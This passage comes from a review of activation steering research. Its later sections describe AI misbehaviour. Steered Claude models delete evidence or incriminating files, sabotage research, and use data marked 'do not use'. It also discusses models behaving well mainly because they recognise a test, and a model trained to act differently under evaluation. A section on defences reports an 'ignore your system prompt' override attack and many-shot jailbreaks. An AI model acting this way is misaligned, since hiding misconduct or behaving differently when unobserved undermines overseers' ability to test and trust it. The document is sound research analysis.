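Steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests worked by the usual tests, but it also made the models less safe against jailbreaks. With a difference-in-means vector, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 92% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 84%. Its safety score on plain harmful requests, where 1 is best, fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, but when harmful requests came inside a jailbreak, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. The safety score under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method,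 by 0.05 to 0.30.

This may be because harmful requests inside a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over what they learned in training. The models used relevant documents more, as intended, but irrelevant ones also misled them more often.

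*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that a vector derived from one narrow task can make a model behave harmfully on many unrelated subjects.

### Removing the harmful part

If the refusal direction is the wrong component to remove, training might find a better one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned a unit direction r for each vector and subtracted the vector's component along it:

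v* = v − (r·v)r

They chose r to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, provided that the steered answers stayed close to those from the original vector and refusals of harmless requests did not increase. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name. The table shows average attack success at a strength of 1, across three behaviours and seven kinds of test.

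| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average for each model, the edited vectors had between 88% and 113% of the original effect on the target behaviour. They also withstood three kinds of attack that the training had not included. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions rose by up to about four points compared with the original vector.

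Li and Kasneci conclude that steering's harm to safety is largely separable from its benefit. That is a fair reading for these vectors, and it suggests that the side effects can be repaired. However, both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, so the training must have done more than undo the damage. The main tests also covered only three behaviours, chosen because they are the easiest to steer. Side effects might be harder to repair for a vector that barely affects its target.

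### Why other papers found little damage

These results seem to contradict earlier findings by Panickssery and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Cao and Zhang's team, who all reported that steering caused little or no loss of knowledge.

Steering strength explains part of the difference. When Li and Kasneci steered the Llama model with unedited vectors, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose by 0.4 points at strength 0.5, 8.0 at strength 1 and 24.4 at strength 1.5. Testing only up to 0.5 would have revealed almost no problem. Turner and colleagues' cleanest results also came from weak steering.

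The number of layers steered probably matters too. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at one layer, while Stickland and colleagues used 21, so even a low strength could add up to a large disturbance. Turner and colleagues' early-layer results suggest that which layers are steered can also matter. But none of these comparisons changed only the number of layers, so it is unclear how much of the conversational loss comes from steering at so many layers.

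The choice of test seems to matter most. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU requires only one letter per question, whereas MT-Bench requires whole answers, in which an early mistake can affect everything after it. Neither test involves an attack. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight had checked fluency or general abilities, and two had checked behaviour closely related to the target, but none had checked whether that behaviour held up under attack.

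Their experiments ran all the tests on the same vectors at the same strengths. Four of the five methods caused no significant loss of fluency, general knowledge or mathematical ability on any model, yet all four made jailbreaks more successful. The fifth, which trained its vector directly on example answers, cut one Qwen model's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

With steering, Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general abilities, fell from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, although Li and colleagues write that their models' performance was virtually unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.1% without steering and between 42.9% and 58.4% with it. Gemma scored 22.0% with every vector and with none, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed a loss. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models got exactly the same score under every vector, so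 the steering may not have been active at all.

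## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The side effects of steering would be worth accepting if it controlled models better than the alternatives. Most papers that proposed a steering method reported that it did. For each paper in their survey that made such a comparison, Wehner and colleagues recorded which approach controlled the target behaviour better.

| Representation engineering compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
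|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Methods that adjust next-token probabilities | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The survey's text gives a total of 24 papers comparing representation engineering with prompting and 25 comparing it with fine-tuning, while its table lists one more of each. By either count, representation engineering did better in roughly 70% to 75% of the comparisons. Only seven papers also compared how much representation engineering and prompting damaged other abilities, and representation engineering did less damage in four of them.

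Most of these comparisons come from papers promoting a steering method, so weak prompts may explain some of steering's wins. Researchers usually try many layers and strengths for the vector but write the prompt only once. Suppose a vector works exactly as well as a prompt at every strength, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 14 independent measurements will on average be 8 or 9 points too high, so a vector tried at 14 strengths will tend to appear better than a prompt tried once. Testing the chosen strength on fresh questions removes this bias, but the vector still benefits from having been tuned more than the prompt.

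The test questions can also favour the vector. A vector built from hundreds of multiple-choice questions can pick up the set's format and quirks, which helps on other questions from the same set. A one-sentence prompt contains none of this information, so a fairer prompt would include some of the same questions as worked examples.

The tally also counts each paper once, however many behaviours it tested. It classes ReFT and BiPO as representation engineering, but both train by gradient descent, so in some of the wins over fine-tuning, one kind of training beat another.

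The survey covers four papers that combined representation engineering with a prompt, a fine-tuned model or a decoding method. In all four, the combination gave more control than either part alone. Researchers usually tried combining methods when their method alone had done worse than the alternatives.

### A steering vector for Gemini

Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind tested steering on Gemini 1.5, a family of commercial models from 2024. They hoped that steering vectors would improve performance more than fine-tuning or worked examples could, and with less data. They also hoped to make vectors quickly enough to counter new problems, such as a jailbreak that had just appeared.

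Contrastive activation addition had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that this success did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team therefore used BiPO to train its vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, it put the same questions into the prompt as worked examples and, separately, trained a LoRA on them.

In the first results, on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 points and the worked examples raised it by 4. Some vectors raised accuracy by about 11 points without lowering scores on a range of general tests. In one experiment, one training step on one question raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 10.5 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1 point. A group at Google that wanted to use the method strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

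When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the vector improved TruthfulQA scores only slightly and lowered MMLU scores. The team concluded that a real product would need conditional steering.

Google then released an updated version of Gemini 1.5, and almost all of these advantages disappeared. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
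| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector worked about as well as before, but the new version of the model learned far more from examples in its prompt. In hindsight, the team thought the first version had been unusually bad at this, and that noticing it earlier would have saved a lot of time. The vector's large lead in the first round had depended on that weakness, which made the baseline look poor.

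Other advantages also disappeared. With the second version, the group inside Google strongly preferred the system prompt. Steering now made written answers to TruthfulQA questions slightly worse, which the team confirmed in a blind comparison of answer pairs. Training on a single question no longer produced a significant gain. A LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions, so the vector had no clear advantage in data efficiency.

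One of the early successes came from a data error. The team had tested whether its TruthfulQA vectors also helped on HaluEval, a benchmark for recognising made-up answers, and reported accuracy on one part rose from 25% to 56%. But the data had the right and wrong answers reversed. If each question had two possible answers, accuracy actually fell from 75% to 44%.

The team stopped the project because the vectors no longer beat simpler methods. The final TruthfulQA scores, 92.6% and 95%, were close to a tie. The test had a few hundred questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gap could be partly chance. But matching a prompt is not enough to justify adding steering to a commercial model, especially when the written answers got worse.

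The team also inspected TruthfulQA's questions, judged the multiple-choice version to be of low quality, and suspected that the vector had merely made the model rely on simple patterns in the answers. The success of the worked examples fits this suspicion, because they cannot contain the facts needed for unrelated questions and so probably conveyed something general, such as avoiding the answer that sounds most familiar. These doubts apply most directly to Zou and colleagues, whose largest gains came from the multiple-choice version. Li and colleagues tested inference-time intervention mainly on written answers, although the questions came from the same collection.

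### A common test for 500 concepts

The Gemini team tested one method on one main dataset. In January 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on the same 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The concepts, which included the Golden Gate Bridge, came from machine-written descriptions of SAE features.

The task was to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated request. For each concept, the steering methods learned from 72 answers that included it, written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 72 that did not, written by the Gemma model itself. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which the researchers put before the request.

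A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it responded to the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method cannot score well if it repeats the concept in broken sentences or produces good answers that omit the concept. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests, then scored the best strength on five other requests.

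They also tested how well each method could detect whether a text contained a concept. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
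| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it steered poorly, with an average score of 0.239. Because the ratings are whole numbers, every answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so at least 76% of its answers must have received a 0 on one or more of the three ratings. For prompting, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 11%.

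The linear probe differed most between the two tests, ranking second at detection and close to last at steering. The detection test may also have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914.

The researchers' own new method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction w both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. During training, it measures the concept at each token by projecting the activation onto w and setting negative results to zero. It then multiplies w by the average of the strongest measurements, adds the result to the activations, and adjusts w to make the example answers more likely. After training, it steers by adding a multiple of w, as with any other steering vector. On the smaller Gemma model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one of the two layers tested, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. On the larger model, it scored at most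 0.630, while prompting rose to about 1.07.

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The comparison with fine-tuning, though not the one with prompting, depends on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues grouped it with the fine-tuning methods, but Wehner and colleagues would have counted it as representation engineering, and it did better than LoRA.

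### What AxBench leaves out

A prompt can easily add a topic to an answer. AxBench did not test whether steering can change a model's honesty, restore refusals under attack or overcome a model's reluctance to follow an instruction. Its concepts also tend to concern particular words, because automatic descriptions of SAE features often miss more abstract ideas. AxBench acknowledges that this probably explains part of the SAEs' poor result.

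The training examples may have put difference in means at a disadvantage. Answers with the concept came from GPT-4o mini, and answers without it came from Gemma, usually in response to different requests. Subtracting one average from the other therefore leaves a vector that contains both the concept and the difference between the two models' writing styles. Matched pairs, as in contrastive activation addition, would have cancelled more of this difference. The vector can still detect the concept well if the test texts differ in the same ways.

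AxBench tested only one family of models and relied on a language model's ratings of short answers, so it is unsafe to generalise from its exact scores. But it covered far more concepts than earlier comparisons, used written answers and included a serious attempt at prompting, so it is better evidence about everyday steering than the survey's tally.

### Better training narrows the gap

In May 2025, several of the same researchers proposed reference-free preference steering (RePS), a new way to train steering vectors, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They were responding to a problem with BiPO, which scores an answer by how much steering changes its probability relative to the original model. This encourages the steered model to stay close to the original. But an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is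 extremely unlikely in the original model, so a steered model that stays close to it may never produce one.

RePS drops the comparison with the original model's probabilities from the ratio. For a request x, let y⁺ be an answer with the concept and y⁻ one without it, and let n⁺ and n⁻ be their lengths in tokens. With the vector added, training tries to increase

D = (β/n⁺) log P(y⁺ | x) − (1/n⁻) log P(y⁻ | x)

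The original model still sets the weight β, which is at least 1 and grows when that model assigns y⁺ a much lower probability than y⁻. Training therefore gives the most weight to the most unusual answers. A second term trains the opposite task by removing the vector's component from the activations and rewarding the model for preferring the answer without the concept. The researchers also vary the steering strength at random during training so that the vector works at more than one strength.

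The table compares AxBench scores for prompting and for single vectors trained in three ways. "Standard training" simply makes the example answers more likely. The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and longer answers, so their scores can't be compared with Gemma 2's.

| Model | Prompting | BiPO | Standard training | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
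| Gemma 2, 2 billion, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.486 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.547 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat prompting only on the smallest model, at one of the two layers. In the four settings with larger models, prompting led by 0.18 to 0.45 points. RePS beat BiPO by a wide margin in every comparison, so BiPO's success on Llama 2 poorly predicted its performance on this task.

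The most surprising result is in the column for standard training, which averages 0.65 over the four settings. In the original AxBench tests, a vector trained on the same principle averaged 0.026 over the same settings, the worst result of any steering method. The researchers improved the training by varying the steering strength, and they searched more widely for good hyperparameters. So much of the improvement since the first AxBench results came from better training practice, and the new objective added a smaller amount. A low score in the original table is also weak evidence that a method cannot work.

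### Learning from the prompt itself

The steering methods that came closest to prompting in 2026 imitated it. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vector so that the steered model's next-token probabilities matched those of the unsteered model after a prompt containing the concept. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model, the method scored 0.992, just below prompting's 1.075. It needed careful tuning, since it scored only 0.238 at a fixed strength of 1.

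In *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026), Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs studied how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took an answer written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and ran the model on it twice, once after the full prompt and once with the instruction removed. The difference in activations at each token is the instruction's effect on that token. The effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally.

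They therefore trained a replacement for the prompt that, like CLAS, sets the strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned. If w·h + b is −1 at some token, ReLU turns it into 0 and the activation there doesn't change. If it is 2, the method adds 2αz. In the main version, training brings the steered activations as close as possible to those produced by the prompt. For two of the three sets of tests, the researchers also discarded prompted answers that were incoherent or did not show the behaviour, so that the method would not learn to reproduce them.

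When applied at every layer, this method scored higher on AxBench than prompting did in the original paper. The table compares it with the other methods at layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model. For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte include HyperSteer, a 2025 method that trains a second network to produce the intervention for each request.

| Method | First AxBench result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | January 2025 | 0.322 |
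| LoRA | January 2025 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | January 2025 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | May 2025 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 2025 | 1.091 |
| Bao and colleagues' vector | 2026 | 0.992 |
| Prompt replacement, one layer | May 2026 | 0.900 |
| Prompt replacement, all layers | May 2026 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | January 2025 | 1.075 |

Steering's lead over prompting is small, and Heyman and Vandeputte reused the prompting score from the original AxBench paper. Steering methods had improved for more than a year, but the prompt used for comparison had not changed. On the smaller Gemma model, steering had a larger lead, 0.871 to 0.731, but the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

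Most of the gain on this model seems to have come from imitating the prompt's activations and steering at all layers, rather than from varying the strength by token. A constant vector that imitated the prompt at every layer scored 1.053, almost as much as the variable one. At a single layer, the constant vector scored 0.903 and the variable one 0.900.

Tests on personality traits gave similar results. The researchers steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and compared the methods at the same level of coherence. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary difference-in-means vector scored 28.9 out of 100, prompting scored 91.5 and the prompt replacement scored 92.5. The replacement also beat prompting on the other two models, by 0.7 and 12.3 points. These results show that steering can match a good prompt on small models, but training the replacement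 requires a prompt that already works.

The method did less well on formatting instructions, such as writing a given number of sections. A single direction cannot easily represent both "write sections" and how many to write, and prompting remained clearly better on the largest of the four models tested. Steering helped more when it accompanied the instruction:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering at one layer |
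|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85.7% | 93.1% |

The figures are the share of instructions the model followed. Coherence fell a little on all four models, most on Mistral, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. The result agrees with the four papers on combined methods in the survey and may be the most useful one for people who already have a reasonable prompt.

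### Did the SAEs have the wrong labels?

Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, disputed AxBench's verdict on SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), they claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines and argue that AxBench often steered with a feature whose label did not describe what the feature does.

They made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in each post, then looked for a tag that appeared on the same posts. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches on each site.

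On several of the 11 sites, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench tests. They still scored below prompting, mostly because the answers were less fluent and less relevant. The features put the concept into the answer almost as often as a prompt did.

This is good evidence that bad labels had lowered SAEs' scores. It does not show that SAEs are as good as LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were simpler and that LoRA might have improved on them too. The SAE result also relies on selecting the 50 features that best matched a tag, which a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept cannot do.

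Jørgensen and Hansen also found several cases in which the language model gave a concept rating of 0 to an answer that clearly contained the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the model on some of the ratings, but the trial found no clear evidence that the model favoured one steering method over another.

### Three wins against a short prompt

Xenos and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion for all three models they tested, but scored lower than prompting on AxBench. The table gives their results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

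| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Contrastive activation addition | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Five personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| AxBench | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Even contrastive activation addition, the method from 2023, beat the prompt on three of the four tests. Steering may suit broad qualities such as mood and personality better than specific topics, or the prompt may have been weak. For each concept, the researchers tuned the steering methods but used a single short instruction as the prompt. On TruthfulQA, this model did worse with their instruction than with none, so beating it proves little. On the personality test, the lead over prompting on Qwen3-8B was only half a point, 86.3 to 85.8.

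The comparison between steering methods is more informative and helps to explain why difference in means did so poorly on AxBench. In a separate experiment, Xenos and colleagues built vectors from examples, about 90% of which concerned one group of topics. An unfiltered vector scored 0.306, down from 0.565 with a balanced set of examples. Their method, which filters out variation that the target shares with other concepts, still scored 0.543. Incidental differences in the training examples can therefore nearly halve a vector's score, even if the model represents the concept well.

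Neither this experiment nor the earlier replies show how steering would compare on the strongest current models, because the largest Gemma model in these tests had 27 billion parameters. Both the Gemini project and AxBench suggest that prompting works better on better models, and there is less evidence that steering improves as much. From the smaller to the larger Gemma 2 model, the average rose by 0.36 for prompting and by 0.08 for RePS vectors.

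### When a prompt is the wrong rival

Prompting works only if the model follows the prompt, which matters most when a user tries to override it. The RePS paper tested this with 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts. For each rule, the researchers either gave the model the rule as an instruction or subtracted a vector for the forbidden behaviour from its activations. The user then told the model to ignore its system prompt. The table gives the scores for the two larger models, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

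| Defence | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector subtracted | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The instruction protected the larger model less well, probably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's. Steering has the advantage here that its advocates hoped for in 2023, because a user cannot simply cancel the vector with words. In a separate test where users merely asked for content that included an unwanted concept, prompting still suppressed the concept better than steering did.

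A second attack filled the prompt with many examples of the rule being broken. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector held up much better than an instruction at the start, but only about as well as one at the end. However, the model tended to reveal the instruction to the user when it came at the end.

These attacks targeted the prompt, and an attacker who knew about the vector might try a different attack. The finding concerns suppressing one chosen behaviour, so it does not contradict the evidence that steering towards unrelated behaviours can make jailbreaks more successful.

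Prompts can also lose their effect over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%. With their own steering vector, it fell from 93% to 80%. With contrastive activation addition, it fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model began to repeat itself. A good vector's effect can last longer than a prompt's, but five concepts on one small model are too few to show how common this is.

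Saving context is a weaker reason to prefer steering. A vector avoids putting 256 worked examples into every request, but so does a LoRA fine-tune, which did at least as well as the examples on the second version of Gemini. Steering would have to outperform fine-tuning to be the better way to save context.

Prompting is the right baseline for someone choosing how to control a product, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this training can make comparing SAEs with prompts seem unfair. They describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage and accept that this makes it less useful in production. They think its value lies in research. A researcher who believes that a feature represents baseball can turn it up to test whether it makes the model write about baseball, which no prompt can test.

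## Steering as a tool for auditing and experiments on models since 2025

Steering lets a researcher investigate why a model behaved well by changing one thing inside the model, keeping the prompt the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. Rewording the prompt is a less clean test because new words also give the model new information. Since 2025 Anthropic has used steering in this way to test its models before release, and other researchers have used it to study how models acquire traits and what they can report about themselves. For these purposes a vector has to change the intended thing and little else, but it doesn't have to control the model better than a prompt does.

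### Persona vectors

In July 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published *Persona Vectors*, a study done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They automated the preparation of contrast data from only a trait's name and a short description.

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and instructions for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
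2. The model under study answers half of the questions under each system prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that match their prompt.
3. The researchers average the activations over each answer and take the difference in means between the two groups.

They tested the vectors on the other 20 questions. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the models were a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

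One use is monitoring a model before it answers. The researchers projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector. Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, this projection correlated with the trait's strength in the answer at 0.75 to 0.83, accounting for 56% to 69% of the variation. Most of the correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, and the correlations within one kind were weaker. The projection is therefore better at detecting an instruction to be evil than a slight drift in an ordinary conversation.

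The vectors also tracked changes during fine-tuning on datasets that either displayed a trait openly or only contained mistakes, such as bad medical advice or wrong solutions to maths problems. The more fine-tuning shifted the activations along a trait's vector, the more the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. But a vector for one trait also predicted changes in other traits, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so a shift along the "evil" vector does not show which trait has changed.

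Chen and colleagues screened data before training by comparing the answers in a dataset with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers lie further along the sycophancy vector, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. When they tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the highest-scoring examples did increase sycophancy. Some of these examples, such as romantic role-play, had looked harmless to a judge model.

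Their most surprising method adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training. Suppose the model's reading along the vector is 1, and the training answers are most likely when it is 4. Ordinary training raises the reading to 4 by changing the weights. If the researchers add 3 during training, the weights change little in that direction, and the reading falls back to about 1 once they remove the vector. In their experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, whereas subtracting the vector after training lowered MMLU scores.

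A prompt can do something similar. Later in 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues reduced an unwanted trait by telling a model to show it during training and then dropping the instruction. So the clearest advantage of persona vectors is that they can be used to measure a trait before the model answers and before anyone trains on the data. They cover only traits that someone has thought to name and that a system prompt can bring out.

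### Does good behaviour depend on recognising a test?

Developers test for misconduct by placing a model in invented situations, for example as a company's assistant with a chance to delete evidence against itself. If the model detects that the situation is a test, its good behaviour may not predict what it would do in real use. Telling the model that the situation is real does not solve the problem, because that can itself look like part of a test.

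Anthropic's researchers used steering in an experiment described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in 2025. They chose 14 vectors that might represent the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten were SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from contrast pairs, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers subtracted these vectors at every token and counted how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence.

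| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to hide misconduct (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the first set, every vector made the model mention tests less often. The most effective vector produced misaligned actions on 8–9% of the prompts, but most vectors did so on 1% to 5% or on none. On the research scenarios, "a few per cent" means one or a few answers out of 50.

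Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so the team also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length. These reduced talk of tests less than the original steering did and produced no misaligned actions. If the team ran each feature on all 100 prompts, none of the 1,000 answers was misaligned, which is good evidence that disturbance alone does not explain the worse behavior. The control is a weaker comparison for the contrast vectors, because their lengths varied.

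It also doesn't rule out that the chosen vectors directly weakened refusals, which few random features would do strongly. Anthropic thinks its vectors probably didn't mix test recognition with ethics, because the contrast pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour. A stronger check would be to measure each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues later did for other vectors.

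The team ran a separate set of longer tests in which another model invented a scenario and conducted the conversation. When the team suppressed the feature for fake content, Claude trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so it had evidently not forgotten the rule. In another transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic acknowledges might reflect damaged reasoning.

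Steering shows what can change behaviour, so the researchers also checked whether these features matter when nobody is steering. They tested whether the features' activations predicted which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. The activations predicted misalignment only weakly, even among answers that never mentioned a test.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The first two sets of scenarios reasonably support this, but the third does not. The result doesn't prove deception, because recognising a test might prompt the model to apply its principles. It also doesn't measure the rate of misconduct in real use, since the answers came from a steered model in an invented situation.

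### The same test on newer models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its cards on Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing test recognition in that model led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz agreed that recognition was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less. The effect on Mythos Preview was also slight. The same kind of steering reportedly increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

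Comparisons of steering effects between models need care because the researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments adjusted steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent. A larger effect in a later model could therefore mean that its good behaviour depends more on recognising tests, or that the researchers found a better vector or strength.

Test recognition has continued to rise. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of that model's assessment. In November, Help Net Security's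 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For Mythos 5.2, the company also had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a definite choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, yet the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. The objection is a good one, because a judge's opinion that awareness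 shaped a choice is weaker evidence than removing the awareness and seeing whether the choice changes, as the 2025 experiment tried to do.

### Independent tests on open models

Nobody knows how Claude would act if it were sure a scenario was real, so researchers have no correct answer to check a steered result against. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes one way around this, which is to train models to act differently when someone evaluates them. In a 2025 paper, Hua and three colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter model to add type hints, notes on what kind of data a variable holds, to its Python code during tests but not in real use. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue that indicated a test.

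This is the best evidence that the method can recover behaviour that would stay hidden in a test. However, a harmless coding habit that researchers deliberately put into a model may be easier to recover than one a model acquired during ordinary training.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models represented about being tested, what they wrote about it and how steering affected them. A direction computed from 16 contrast pairs separated test questions from real users' requests in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models almost never mentioned a test, and a judge using a scale from 0 to 3 gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a score of 0. The internal reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

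Steering towards "evaluation" still made three of the four models mention tests more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The larger Qwen model responded irregularly and often produced empty answers.

A developer therefore can't conclude that a model has no internal representation of being tested just because it doesn't mention being tested. The steering result is harder to interpret because the vector came from prompts that mention an AI evaluator. Adding it may just make a model write about evaluators, as the wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write about weddings. The questions came from an honesty benchmark, but Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether steering made the answers more or less honest.

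### Can a model tell that someone has steered it?

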